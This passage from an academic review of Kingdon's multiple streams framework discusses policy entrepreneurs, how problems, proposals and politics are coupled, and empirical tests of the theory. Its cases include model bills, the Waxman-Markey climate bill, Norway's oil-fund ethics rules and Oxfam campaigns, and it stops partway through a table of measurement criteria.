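How fully advocates should prepare a proposal depends on what the window is likely to produce. Signé cites a 2024 study by Øvald, which found that the period of high attention produces policy commitments rather than completed proposals. The HMO case fits this finding, since Nixon announced the policy in 1971 and Congress did not pass a law until 1973. If this is typical, a clear design may be enough to win the commitment, and the legal text becomes important only afterwards, when coalitions start to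 bargain over it. Kingdon's warning about arriving late would then apply less strongly.

But a commitment to an idea can achieve very little, as with British prevention policy. Whoever writes the details later will decide much of what the policy does, and they may well never have liked it. Advocates with their own text are better placed to influence that stage. However, a finished draft can go out of date as the surrounding law changes, and advocates may be reluctant to give up wording that took them a year to agree on. A sensible compromise is to settle the design early, draft the provisions that are hardest to get right, and leave the rest until it is clearer which institution will act.

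### Why solutions look for problems

Kingdon took from the garbage can model the idea that solutions often exist before the problems they are used for. He said less about who maintains them until then. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, object that he grouped all the participants in a policy area into one loosely defined community. This makes it hard to see why the streams stay separate, since the same people could be working on problems, proposals and politics at once.

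They suggest that different groups are most active in each stream. Experts who share an understanding of an issue define the problem, and coalitions of politicians, lobbyists and campaigners fight over what to adopt. Proposals come from "instrument constituencies", groups whose members are committed to one policy tool or combination of tools. The term comes from Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons, who studied emissions trading and found academics, consultants, officials, businesses and campaigners working to develop and spread it.

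Members of such a group do not have to agree about the problem. One supporter of emissions trading may want cleaner air as cheaply as possible, another may prefer markets to regulation, and a third may hope to make a living as a permit broker. Many have skills or jobs that depend on the tool, so when one problem is dealt with, or politicians lose interest in it, they have good reason to find another the tool could address. Daniel Béland and Howlett describe this in *How Solutions Chase Problems* (2016). American regulators used trading to phase lead out of petrol in the 1980s. Trading was then used against acid rain, and in 2005 the European Union began using it for carbon dioxide.

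This helps explain how a proposal survives for decades without a window. Somebody always knows the technical details and can answer questions at short notice. Mukherjee and Howlett say these groups are most active while a policy is being worked out, step back while politicians decide, then return to help carry it out and evaluate it.

Specialists in a policy instrument may promote it where another would work better. Officials should therefore not treat their enthusiasm as strong evidence that it suits the current problem, especially if they also recommended it for the previous problem.

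Mukherjee and Howlett's division of labour is mainly a way of organising research, and they leave open how much the groups overlap in practice. The groups can overlap a lot, as when Paul Ellwood developed the idea of the HMO, helped name it and persuaded Nixon's officials to support it, while also arguing for a particular view of what was wrong with American medicine.

Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, made a similar point in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, two years before Kingdon's book appeared. He wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." He thought people like him should develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until they became politically possible.

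Friedman's version differs from Kingdon's in two ways that matter to anyone planning a campaign. Kingdon thought that elections and scheduled renewals also open windows, so advocates do not have to wait for a crisis. "Lying around" also makes preparation sound passive, whereas Kingdon's specialists spend years revising their ideas and recruiting support for them. Friedman did this too, arguing for floating exchange rates from the early 1950s, two decades before the major economies adopted them. His remark describes his own work as a successful advocate, and he offered no test of it.

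### What lawmakers do with prepared material

Some better evidence comes from American state legislatures, where researchers can compare bills with the documents they were copied from. Many state legislators work part-time and have few staff, so a finished bill saves them a lot of work. Several organisations supply such "model bills". The best known is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where conservative legislators and business representatives write them together.

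Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?*, used two datasets on ALEC's bills to find out which lawmakers relied on them. The data supported his expectation that lawmakers would do so when they lacked the time and resources to write their own legislation, especially if they were already sympathetic to business. ALEC in effect provided the policy staff that these legislators did not have.

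Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray (2019), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, studied policies that had spread from state to state and measured how much of each law's text matched earlier states' laws. Legislatures with less staff, lower pay and shorter sessions copied more. The study is mainly about borrowing from other states rather than from interest groups, but its finding is similar. It also suggests that an advocate who gets a well-drafted law passed in one state gives other states a model bill to copy.

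The practice is common, but most copied bills do not become law. In 2019, *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity reported that legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of them, about one in five, had become law.

Matching text proves that lawmakers used a prepared draft, but not that the draft changed what they did. A legislator who wanted a looser environmental rule might have written a clumsier bill to the same effect without it. Organisations also choose what to draft and where to promote it, presumably considering where it is likely to pass. To measure how preparation affects adoption, researchers would need comparable proposals that differed only in whether somebody had drafted them beforehand, and neither study had these.

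An experiment avoids part of this difficulty because the researchers decide who receives what. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with an AI policy think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive a story about AI, expert information, or a more basic message for comparison. The emails also presented AI as either an ethical or an economic issue. The researchers measured engagement, for example by whether someone in the legislator's office clicked on a link to learn more.

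The stories and the expert information increased engagement about equally. Because the messages were assigned at random, the increase was very probably due to what the emails contained. Stories can evidently interest lawmakers in a technical subject too, and specialists who rely on fact sheets alone may benefit from adding them.

However, clicking on a link takes a few seconds, and an aide may have done it. The emails offered information about AI policy rather than a bill to introduce, so the experiment tested an early part of softening up. Schiff and Schiff did not establish whether the legislators who engaged were later more likely to sponsor or vote for an AI law. Finding out could have taken years, because the subject was still new to most state legislatures.

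## How problems, proposals and politics are joined

Getting a law on AI passed takes much more than getting a legislator's office to click on a link about it. Somebody has to couple the problem, the proposal and the politics, mostly by persuading people in office.

Joining problems, proposals and politics takes persuasion because the same facts can support different links between them. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, note that people could treat Covid-19 as a matter of public health, civil rights, the economy or globalisation. A minister could not settle which of these it was by gathering more data. The framework also assumes that most policymakers don't know early on which policies they want, so anyone who offers them a convincing link can influence what they come to prefer.

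### What a policy entrepreneur does

Policy entrepreneurs do much of their work before a window opens, through softening up. Once it opens, they have to argue that their proposal fits the moment and find an office-holder to sponsor it. Afterwards they may have to hold the supporters together and defend the policy while officials introduce it.

London's congestion charge went through all of these stages. A 1999 Act gave the future mayor the power to charge drivers, and in March 2000 a group of transport specialists published a detailed study of how London could do it. Ken Livingstone won the first mayoral election that May and introduced the charge in February 2003. According to research by Geoff Dudley that Herweg and colleagues cite, Livingstone tied his re-election to the scheme's success. He won again in 2004. Few entrepreneurs can make the decision themselves, as he could.

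Everyone else needs what Kingdon called a claim to a hearing, which can come from expertise, from speaking for a powerful group or from holding an important office. Political connections and negotiating skill also help. Kingdon thought persistence was probably the most important quality, because many people have expertise and contacts but few keep going for years.

Researchers can measure some qualities of policy entrepreneurs. One study identified Lisa Jackson, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, as an entrepreneur on greenhouse gases partly because she gave far more speeches on climate change than her predecessors had. Negotiating skill is harder to separate from success. If the only evidence that someone negotiates well is that they got their way, citing their skill doesn't explain the result.

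Some tactics target opponents. Johannesson and Qvist, whose work Signé summarises, describe entrepreneurs who keep opponents out of the preparatory work, limit scrutiny of the controversial parts, and get decision-makers to agree to a reform in small steps before its full extent is visible. These tactics are unattractive and also risky, because the excluded opponents may still have votes on the final decision.

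Who can act as a policy entrepreneur depends partly on the political system and partly on resources. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, expect ministers and officials to have the advantage in defining problems where power is concentrated in the executive. Small groups can compete with ministers and officials where many bodies can block a decision. On resources, Signé cites research by Khanal and colleagues that calls the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can draw attention to a problem, offer their own platforms as the solution and pay for lobbying and research. That description now also fits OpenAI.

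### Which comes first, the problem or the solution

In a 2003 book, Nikolaos Zahariadis distinguished two ways of coupling. In consequential coupling, a problem gets attention first and people then look for a solution. In doctrinal coupling, people already favour a policy and look for a problem that would justify it. He expected consequential coupling in problem windows and doctrinal coupling in political windows.

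This makes sense given what officials need at the time. After a bridge collapses, ministers have to answer questions about bridges, and a proposal unrelated to bridges will look like an evasion. A newly elected government arrives with policies it has promised, and may care less about which problem each one solves.

Zahariadis had earlier studied the 1993 privatisation of British Rail, the state railway. He compared four political windows and two problem windows between 1974 and 1992, including failed attempts at coupling. Herweg and colleagues report that coupling worked differently in the two kinds of window, and that the entrepreneurs' position and strategy mattered. By 1992 the Conservatives had already sold British Telecom, British Gas and the water companies of England and Wales, so they were extending a policy they already favoured to another industry. The study covers only one policy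 in one country, but the failed attempts make it more informative than most studies of a success.

The pattern has exceptions. Republican legislatures loosened gun laws after mass shootings, and the Bush administration used the September 11 attacks to argue for invading Iraq. In both cases the event opened a problem window, but politicians probably already knew what they wanted.

The two modes can also be hard to tell apart, because officials who need a solution quickly will usually find one that somebody has been promoting for years. A researcher has to establish who approached whom. The coupling was consequential if a minister's staff asked around for ideas after an accident, and doctrinal if an advocate brought them a three-year-old plan with a new first page about the accident.

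An advocate can prepare by developing a proposal that several problems could justify. But the advocate can't tie it to a specific accident until that accident happens, and the argument for the connection has to be good, because a proposal that would not have prevented the accident is easy to dismiss.

### Entrepreneurs in a crisis

Petridou and colleagues point out that crises shorten the time for decisions while leaving people unsure about both the causes and the best response. Crises can also endanger a government, as when the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 greatly weakened George W. Bush's second term. A government under this pressure may welcome a proposal that makes it look competent, but it has reason to resist one that implies it was at fault.

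Petridou and colleagues say that researchers know relatively little about how policy entrepreneurs behave in crises. They classify cases by whether the entrepreneur acted proactively or reactively, and by whether the crisis was fast-burning or creeping. In a creeping crisis, such as the spread of antibiotic resistance, an entrepreneur may have years to prepare but never get a single event that draws everyone's attention. A fast-burning crisis draws attention by itself, but the entrepreneur has to compete with everyone else who wants to use it.

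Like Cairney, Petridou and colleagues think the solution should come first, because advocates who publicise a danger without one may open a window for somebody else's remedy. They use their case studies to generate hypotheses, so other researchers still have to test whether proactive entrepreneurs do better.

### When only two of the three are joined

Kingdon also described partial couplings, in which people join only two of the three streams. Advocates may attach a proposal to a problem while no politician is interested. Politicians may want to act on a problem when specialists have not agreed on a proposal, as happened with Clinton's health reform. A proposal can also suit politicians without addressing anything people see as a problem. Kingdon thought a subject had a much better chance of reaching the decision agenda when all three streams were joined.

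Dolan (2021), in *Multiple Partial Couplings in the Multiple Streams Framework*, argues that entrepreneurs can join the three streams gradually, through several partial couplings. She studied Australia's Water Act of 2007, one of the world's first major policies for adapting to climate change, which Parliament passed at the height of the decade-long Millennium Drought. A drought can open a window for such a law, but it can also draw attention away from the distant future, because farmers and towns need water immediately. Dolan found that entrepreneurs dealt with this by issue linking, tying the immediate shortage to the long-term problem of climate change.

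The money helped to join other interests to the same plan. In January 2007, an election year, Prime Minister John Howard announced A$10 billion for water, most of it for the Murray–Darling river basin. Nearly A$6 billion was for modernising irrigation, which appealed to farmers. Another A$3 billion was to address a long-standing concern of environmentalists, that state governments had promised users more water than the rivers could supply.

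In an earlier conference paper on the case, *How Does Extreme Weather Effect Climate Change Adaptation Policy Adoption?*, Dolan (2016) questioned how long reforms made this way would last. The worry was reasonable. Heavy rain ended the drought in 2010, and that October protesters in the farming town of Griffith burned copies of the official guide to the proposed cuts in water use. The Act survived, but the plan the government adopted under it in 2012 made smaller cuts than the guide had suggested. If people support a long-term policy because of a short-term problem, some may stop supporting it when the problem ends.

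The debate over German slaughterhouse law moved from partial to full coupling in a similar way. *Relational coupling of multiple streams* (2022) maps this debate in the German mass media after Covid-19 outbreaks among meat-processing workers. At first, people presented the workers' situation as a problem without connecting it to the main policy proposals. After a focusing event, they joined all three streams, and a law to protect the workers reached the government's agenda in July 2020. A study of media coverage will miss most private lobbying, so people may have made some of these connections before they appeared in the press.

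While the politics are unfavourable, advocates can still pursue partial coupling by establishing that their proposal addresses a recognised problem. They will then need only a willing politician.

### The agenda window and the decision window

A willing politician still has to find the votes, so Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015), in *Straightening the three streams*, divide the process into an agenda window and a decision window. During the agenda window, a policy entrepreneur joins the three streams and gets a proposal onto the agenda. This opens the decision window, in which a "political entrepreneur" tries to assemble a majority for the proposal. The political entrepreneur holds an elected leadership position, for example as the responsible minister, and need not have helped to develop the policy.

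Political entrepreneurs can win votes by making concessions, usually by weakening the proposal. They can also offer a package deal, combining the proposal with something else that reluctant members want. Or they can manipulate people, for instance by presenting the proposal in a way that changes what people think it is for. How much of this they need to do depends on the constitution. A British government with a large majority can usually pass a bill much as drafted, whereas a minority government needs opposition votes. In the United States, most major bills need a majority in the House of Representatives, sixty of the hundred senators and the president's signature.

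In the 2015 model, proposals are already worked out when they enter the decision window. Øvald (2023), in *Advancing the multiple streams framework for decision-making*, disputes this with a study of the ethical rules for Norway's oil fund, which invests the country's petroleum revenue abroad. The study uses 26 interviews, official reports, parliamentary debates and newspaper articles. In the late 1990s, small parties and campaigners suggested several ways to bring ethics into the fund's investments, but the majority in Parliament easily rejected them. Øystein Djupedal, one of the main advocates, admitted that the proposals "were not concrete enough".

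In 2001 the public learned that the fund had invested in a Singaporean company involved in making landmines, which Norway had signed a treaty to ban. The Labour Party, which had opposed general ethical rules, lost badly in that year's election and became more open to them. In June 2002 a parliamentary majority backed an expert commission to write the rules. Its members included former opponents, and the deputy head of the central bank signed its report, which made it hard for critics to argue that the rules were unworkable. Norway adopted them in 2004.

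Advocates therefore got their policy without having a finished proposal when the window opened. But this is a single case, and Øvald accepts that a window can also produce a finished proposal. The advocates also took a risk, because none of the campaign groups had a seat on the commission, and several feared it would weaken the policy.

### A climate bill that passed one house

In American climate policy in 2009 and 2010, by contrast, a detailed proposal reached the agenda quickly but failed in the decision window. It used tradable permits, which had by then reduced sulphur dioxide emissions at low cost and had many experienced supporters. In January 2009 the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, published a blueprint for a law applying such permits to greenhouse gases. Barack Obama took office the same month, with large Democratic majorities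 in both houses of Congress. At the end of March, the congressmen Henry Waxman and Edward Markey released a draft bill that drew heavily on the blueprint.

The sponsors of the Waxman-Markey climate bill made many concessions to get it through the House. They lowered the 2020 target for cutting emissions from 20 percent below 2005 levels to 17 percent. They agreed to give away about 85 percent of the permits at first instead of auctioning them. To satisfy members from farming districts, they let the Department of Agriculture, rather than the Environmental Protection Agency, supervise payments to farmers for reducing emissions. The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with 44 Democrats against it.

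The Senate never voted on the climate bill. Democrats held sixty seats for a few months, but several of their senators came from states that depended on coal or heavy industry, and the party lost a seat in January 2010. Health care reform took up much of the Senate's time, and unemployment was close to 10 percent. John Kerry, Joe Lieberman and Lindsey Graham, the only Republican of the three, tried to put together a package that also included support for nuclear power and offshore drilling. Graham withdrew in April. In July, the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, announced that he did not have the votes.

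More drafting probably would not have saved the bill, which already had more than 1,400 pages of legal text, powerful sponsors and support from major companies. The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in 2013 that its advocates had relied too much on bargaining among insiders and had too little organised support outside Washington. Her explanation is plausible, although a bill that would raise energy prices might have failed in a deep recession whatever its supporters did. Either way, the work that got the bill onto the agenda was of limited use in winning the sixty votes it needed.

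### Do entrepreneurs make a difference?

Kingdon judged policy entrepreneurs to be very or somewhat important in 15 of his 23 case studies and unimportant in only three. This count may exaggerate their influence, because people explaining a policy after it has passed tend to look for somebody who brought it about, and equally energetic people may have failed elsewhere without anyone writing about them.

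Mintrom (1997), in *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation*, reduced this difficulty by including states where nothing happened. He studied school choice, which lets parents choose a school instead of having the authorities assign one, in the 48 contiguous American states from 1987 to 1992. He surveyed members of each state's education policy elite by post, and from their answers identified entrepreneurs promoting school choice in 26 states.

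Mintrom then used event history analysis, which estimates how likely a legislature is each year to take a step it has not yet taken. He accounted for rival explanations, such as a state's own characteristics and the influence of other states. Where entrepreneurs were present and active, legislatures were significantly more likely both to consider school choice and to approve it.

Wikisum's *Mintrom*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, raises two good objections. Entrepreneurs may emerge where the government already seems receptive, so some of those states would have acted without them. People also remember winners better than losers, so survey respondents may have been more likely to name an entrepreneur in states where school choice had done well. Both would make entrepreneurs look more effective than they were. The control variables address the first objection only if they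 capture what made a government receptive, and they don't address the second.

Later research also supports Kingdon's emphasis on connections, but it has similar weaknesses. Mintrom and Vergari (1998), in *Policy Networks And Innovation Diffusion*, found that entrepreneurs who were more involved in policy networks were significantly more likely to achieve their legislative goals. But people may also be keener to work with an advocate who already looks likely to win, which could explain part of the link.

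Vallett (2021), in *Policy entrepreneurs have more power in the policy process than we give them credit for*, studied Erin's Law, which provides for teaching children about preventing sexual abuse and is named after Erin Merryn, a survivor who has campaigned for it across the United States. Vallett found that an entrepreneur's influence was the most important factor in whether a state adopted the law, and that lawmakers were especially ready to listen when they lacked resources of their own. Merryn wants the law in every state, so her apparent influence is less likely to come from choosing only easy states, although she still has to choose where to campaign first. Few legislators would want to be seen opposing this law, so the result may not carry over to policies with organised opponents.

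Fracking, the extraction of gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure, did have organised supporters and opponents. More than 170 municipalities in New York had passed bans or moratoria by June 2014, when the state's highest court upheld their right to do so. Gwen Arnold, who studied the people trying to influence these local decisions, argues that people can become policy entrepreneurs when their way of life is threatened. If she is right, some entrepreneurs appear where they have the most to lose, even if they are unlikely to succeed.

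That would make the first objection to Mintrom's study less serious in cases like this one, but it creates another problem. A town that expects drilling may have both more campaigners and more councillors who are worried about it themselves. If the town bans fracking, anyone who compares it with a town that has no gas would credit the campaigners with a ban that the councillors might have passed anyway.

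## How well the theory has stood up to testing

Once a reform has passed, researchers can easily identify a policy window, a problem, a proposal and an entrepreneur. Kingdon's theory can therefore seem to explain any outcome afterwards while predicting little. If Congress had voted down HMOs in 1973, someone could have used the theory to explain the defeat by saying that the streams had never properly joined.

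Critics have long objected to this. Herweg and colleagues report that Paul Sabatier, an influential theorist of the policy process, complained in 2007 that the framework was hard to falsify because it lacked explicit hypotheses and its concepts were fluid. They also quote Cairney and Zahariadis on the criticism that the framework serves as a "deus ex machina", the god lowered onto the stage in ancient plays to resolve the plot.

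Evidence could still count against Kingdon's theory. The theory implies, for example, that governments will rarely adopt a major policy after a crisis if nobody had worked on it beforehand. A researcher could check this by dating the origins of many policies, including ones that failed, but few have tried anything like this.

### What the reviews found

In *A River Runs Through It* (2016), Michael Jones and six co-authors reviewed more than 300 journal articles that applied the framework between 2000 and 2013. They found that researchers share Kingdon's vocabulary but "do not all share the same definition of concepts", and they called the literature "rudderless". More than three-quarters of the applications they counted concerned North America or Europe.

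According to Herweg and colleagues, the reviews show that most scholars who use the framework do not test its hypotheses. The problem with definitions is extreme in research on the European Union, where Herweg and Zahariadis found that every study defined the politics stream differently. Results can't accumulate when studies define the same terms differently. For example, one researcher may count a proposal as ready once an academic has published the idea, and another only once a ministry has a draft bill. Both may then report that a ready proposal came before the law, but mean different things.

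Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, assessed the theory's overall contribution. They credited Kingdon with a real influence on later theories of policymaking but thought much of the applied research engaged with those theories only superficially. They wanted new studies to show that they understood the framework properly, offer something its other users could build on, and connect with wider policy research. Part of the problem is that the framework is so easy to pick up that anyone can sort a newspaper account of a reform into problems, proposals and politics in an afternoon.

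Research applying the framework has grown since then. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard handbook chapters on his framework. Two coders kept only the 334, about one in ten, whose abstracts explicitly said that they applied, tested or examined it. Of the 334 applications, 261 used the framework to explain a particular case or subject, and 73 combined it with other theories. The number of applications per year rose from 19 in 2014 to 59 in 2022. Health and governance were the most common subjects, while only 12 articles dealt with technology. DeLeo and colleagues did not repeat the earlier review's count of which concepts each study examined, so it is largely unclear whether the research has become more rigorous as it has grown.

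### Are the streams really separate?

Kingdon's most discussed assumption is that the streams develop mostly independently. In 1992, Gary Mucciaroni proposed treating them as interdependent, so that a change in one can trigger or reinforce a change in another. For instance, a new government may look for problems that suit its programme, and specialists may stop work on a proposal because they expect the next minister to dislike it.

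In *Participation in Policy Streams* (2010), a study of policy on school violence in Texas, Scott Robinson and Warren Eller tested part of the theory. If problems and solutions come from separate streams, different people should be involved in each. They found instead that people who helped identify problems also tended to help propose solutions.

Defenders of the framework reply that Kingdon claimed only that each stream had its own dynamics, and that he expected to find the same people in more than one. Zahariadis adds that a researcher who assumes people design solutions for problems will read every policy that way, whereas one who starts by assuming the streams are independent has to find evidence of a connection.

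This reply is reasonable, but it makes the streams' independence more of a research method than a finding about governments. It also protects the theory from Robinson and Eller's result only by giving up a testable prediction.

The case for preparing proposals early depends on proposals taking longer to develop than windows stay open. This could be true even if the streams weren't independent and the same people worked on the problem, the proposal and the politics.

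### Trouble in the garbage can

*Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001), by Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts, criticizes the garbage can model, which was Kingdon's starting point. It argues that Cohen, March and Olsen's verbal theory does not match their computer simulation. The verbal theory describes people drifting haphazardly in and out of decisions. In the simulation, the decision-makers all follow the same rule and have much the same information, so they tend to move together from one choice to the next, and so do the problems.

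Bendor and his co-authors also questioned whether the streams could be independent even in principle, because people bring the problems and solutions to meetings. If a participant stays at home, the problem and solution that person would have raised are absent too. They concluded that researchers should start again from a theory of how individuals with limited time and information make choices.

Johan Olsen, one of the model's creators, replied that its critics were judging it by too narrow an idea of political science. Kingdon's defenders can more easily reply that his conclusions never depended on the simulation. He took a few ideas from the garbage can model and compared them with what people in Washington told him, so a flaw in the 1972 program does not make his interviews less informative.

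The complaint about people carrying problems and solutions is harder to dismiss. Howlett, McConnell and Perl (2013) similarly argued that Kingdon's metaphors obscure research findings. "The streams merged" poorly explains how a law came about unless it refers to something particular people did.

### Where are the institutions?

Kingdon studied one country over a few years, so he could take for granted that it had a president, two legislative chambers and independent interest groups. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım observe that he never explicitly discussed how institutions affect each part of his framework, though his account contains many clues. Researchers who applied the framework elsewhere had to add rules about institutions. In Germany's parliamentary system, for example, political entrepreneurs needed different strategies than in the American system.

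Bolukbasi and Yıldırım respond by adding institutions to every element of the theory. These institutions include formal rules, such as constitutions and electoral systems, and informal ones, such as norms and the legacy of past policies. Informal rules can lead two countries to treat the same condition differently. For example, officials in a liberal, English-speaking welfare state may welcome the pressures of globalisation, while officials in a Scandinavian one may see them as a threat.

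This makes the framework more realistic but also harder to refute. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım say that their list of rules is not exhaustive and that its categories overlap, so a researcher whose prediction fails can usually find another rule to explain why. They offer the list as a guide for future case studies and illustrate it with existing ones rather than testing it.

Institutions probably also affect how useful a ready-made proposal is. American state legislatures with few staff copy more of their laws from elsewhere. A ministry with hundreds of policy officials can write its own bills, so it may need outsiders' drafts much less.

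### Foreign aid in numbers

Statistical tests of the framework are rare. In *A Multiple Streams Model of U.S. Foreign Aid Policy*, Travis and Zahariadis (2002) built a statistical model to explain how much aid the United States gave to other countries. Their explanatory factors included trade ties, a recipient's socialist orientation, human needs, and the ideologies of the administration and the Senate. These factors interacted with changes to the amount already being spent.

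Interaction is what makes the model a test of something like Kingdon's theory. In a simplified version with two factors, the equation would be

aid = a + b × need + c × party + d × (need × party).

If *d* is zero, need and party contribute to the aid budget independently of each other. Otherwise, the effect of a country's need depends on which party is in charge. Under Kingdon's theory, we should expect *d* not to be zero, because he thought that problems and politics worked in combination.

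Travis and Zahariadis found significant conditional relationships for both economic and security aid. Factors outside the United States generally mattered more than domestic ones. Travis (2010), in *Problems, Politics, and Policy Streams*, found a similar pattern in American aid to Africa from 1982 to 2003. When control of the presidency or Congress changed, policymakers weighed the external factors differently in deciding on economic aid.

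These results support the idea that politics affects how governments respond to problems, but they provide almost no evidence about the value of a prepared proposal. An aid budget exists every year, with staff and procedures to spend it, so officials always have an option available and need only decide how much to change it. Because every case includes a ready option, the results can't show what happens without one.

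### Comparing Swiss cantons

Switzerland's 26 cantons carry out much of federal policy and have considerable freedom in how they do it, so researchers can compare governments that face the same national law at the same time. Sager and Thomann (2016) did this in *Multiple streams in member state implementation* to study why cantons enabled asylum seekers to enter the labour market between 2000 and 2003.

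The study compared cantons using qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions go with an outcome. Comparing cantons reduces the risk of attributing a success to something that was present everywhere, such as a national scandal, which can't explain why one canton acted and its neighbour did not. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım cite the study for the point that established norms and traditions influence how officials perceive a problem. In *Fixing Federal Faults*, Sager, Rüefli and Thomann (2019) later took a similar approach to health care, asking why cantons added their own measures to those planned in federal policy.

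The strength of this design also limits how well it tests the claim about ready proposals. Cantons can easily see what their neighbours are doing, and the instruments for letting asylum seekers work are ordinary. The cantons therefore probably differed less in the proposals available to them than in their politics and in how officials saw the problem. A better test would need governments that wanted to act but had no ready proposal to adopt.

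### Twenty-four campaigns by Oxfam

In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts*, Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues compared 24 attempts by the charity Oxfam and its local partners to influence governments in 20 countries. The cases came from independent reviews, commissioned by Oxfam, of randomly selected projects between 2003 and 2017. Because the cases were chosen without regard to the result, the data include failures as well as successes, a welcome exception in research on Kingdon's theory.

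The researchers looked at whether projects changed policy, including programmes, procedures and budgets, and whether they expanded "civic space", the opportunities that citizens and organisations have to influence policy. Eight of the 15 attempts to change policy succeeded, as did 15 of the 22 attempts to expand civic space. Thirteen projects are included in both totals.

Shephard and colleagues then coded five conditions for each case:

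- Oxfam itself played a prominent role, rather than leaving the lead to a local partner.
- The campaigners made use of a policy window.
- They targeted more than one level of government.
- They worked with officials and politicians as insiders.
- They put pressure on them as outsiders, for instance through protests.

For most conditions, a case could score 1, 0.75, 0.25 or 0, depending on how fully it fitted the description. Each case also has a score *x* on a combination of conditions and a score *y* on the outcome. The *consistency* of the combination is the sum, over all cases, of the smaller of *x* and *y*, divided by the sum of the *x* scores. It is close to 1 when cases that have the combination also have the outcome. The *coverage* is the same sum divided by the sum of the *y* scores, and it measures how much of the outcome the combination accounts for.

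No campaign changed policy without at least some insider work, but insider work alone was not enough. In the analysis, two combinations led to policy change. In one, local campaigners with inside access used a policy window and targeted several levels of government. In the other, local campaigners combined inside access with outside pressure. Oxfam stayed in the background in both. Together the two combinations had a very high consistency of 0.95 but a coverage of only 0.56, so they left much of the success unexplained.

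A case from Bolivia illustrates the first combination. The country adopted a new constitution in 2009, and there was a proposal for a social auditing law in La Paz. A local organisation, Fundación Jubileo, used its connections, including one with the city's archbishop, to push for the law. An evaluator concluded that the law would not have passed without the organisation's efforts.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because there are only 15 cases. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways (2⁵), so at least 17 combinations have no case. Each of the two successful combinations rests on two cases, so scoring one campaign differently could change the result.

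Policy windows mattered less consistently than one might expect from Kingdon's theory. Only two of the four combinations that expanded civic space included the use of a window. Shephard and colleagues suggest, as an idea to test with better data, that windows may matter more for opening up civic space than for changing policy.

None of the five conditions records whether the campaigners had a worked-out proposal. This is also hard to infer from the score for using a window, because campaigners who missed a window (0.25) and those who never had one (0) both count as mostly lacking the condition. The analysis therefore can't compare open windows in which campaigners were prepared with open windows in which they were not. Shephard and colleagues say they wanted to refine Kingdon's concepts, not to test his framework, so their study doesn't prove that the whole theory works in 20 countries.

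### Why successful reforms cannot settle the matter

Most case studies begin with a policy that a government adopted. Suppose a researcher collects 17 such policies and finds that advocates had a ready proposal in 16 of them. Whether this is strong evidence for preparing in advance depends on how often advocates also had a ready proposal in windows that closed without a new policy.

The 17 successes would look the same whether or not preparation made a difference. Suppose they came from 100 policy windows. If advocates were ready in 80 of those windows, 16 of the 80 led to a new policy (20 percent), compared with one of the other 20 (5 percent), so success was four times as likely when advocates were ready. But if advocates were ready in 94 of the windows, the rates were 16 out of 94 and one out of six, both about 17 percent, and preparation made no difference.

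The second version is quite realistic. In an established field like health or transport, somebody nearly always has a proposal, and many are fairly detailed, as the Waxman-Markey climate bill was.

Cases where a policy was adopted are more useful as evidence against the stronger claim that a worked-out proposal is necessary. A single clear case of adoption without such a proposal would refute the claim. Norway's ethical rules for its oil fund come close, because a commission worked them out after the window had opened. The claim is therefore probably false if taken literally. A weaker version, that somebody has to work out a proposal before the government can adopt it, is true but hardly worth testing.

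To find out whether preparation makes change more likely, researchers need to study windows in which no one had prepared and windows in which prepared proposals failed. A few studies examine failures. Herweg and colleagues praise one on the Nixon administration's idea of a national sales tax to pay for schools, which attributes the failure to the politics stream. Michael Münter's book on British devolution also looks useful, because it covers both the failed attempt of the 1970s and the successful one of the 1990s.

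The Scottish case suggests that having a finished text is not enough. Parliament passed a complete Scotland Act in 1978, but it never took effect. Although 51.6 percent of those who voted in the 1979 referendum supported it, they made up less than the 40 percent of the whole electorate that the law required. In the 1990s, supporters of devolution worked out a new scheme in the Scottish Constitutional Convention, and they could show broad agreement in Scotland by the time Labour won the 1997 election. The new government was also far more favourable to devolution and had a huge majority, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their preparation from that of the election.

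Annemieke van den Dool's *The Multiple Streams Framework in a Nondemocracy* (2023) examines why China did not ban the sale of live poultry nationwide, although live markets had spread dangerous bird flu and several cities had closed theirs. She concludes that a national ban was infeasible. This fits Kingdon's view that a proposal must be workable before a policy window can help it. It is in tension with Zhu's finding that infeasible proposals in China can have an advantage, though a proposal may well attract attention because it is difficult and then fail for the same reason.

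Other failures have little to do with readiness. In a paper listed in *Multiple Streams Framework*, the programme for a 2025 panel at an International Public Policy Association conference, Clyde Maningo finds that a Philippine bill against discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity stalled even though a policy solution was available. Opponents presented the bill as a threat to the family and to constitutional freedoms, and legislators feared losing support among religious conservatives, concerns that a more polished draft would not have answered.

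### Putting measures on the concepts

Since 2019, researchers have tried harder to make the framework testable. Fabian Engler and Nicole Herweg published an article that year on the obstacles to applying the framework to medium and large numbers of cases. Herweg and colleagues have since proposed what a researcher must observe before claiming that each part was in place. Their central hypothesis is that a subject is more likely to reach the agenda if a window opens, the three streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the subject.

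| Concept | What a researcher should look for |
|---|---|
| Problem stream | An indicator, event or feedback drew policymakers' attention to a condition, and somebody persuaded them that it was a problem |
| Policy stream | At least one proposal is feasible, fits specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and appeals to decision-makers |
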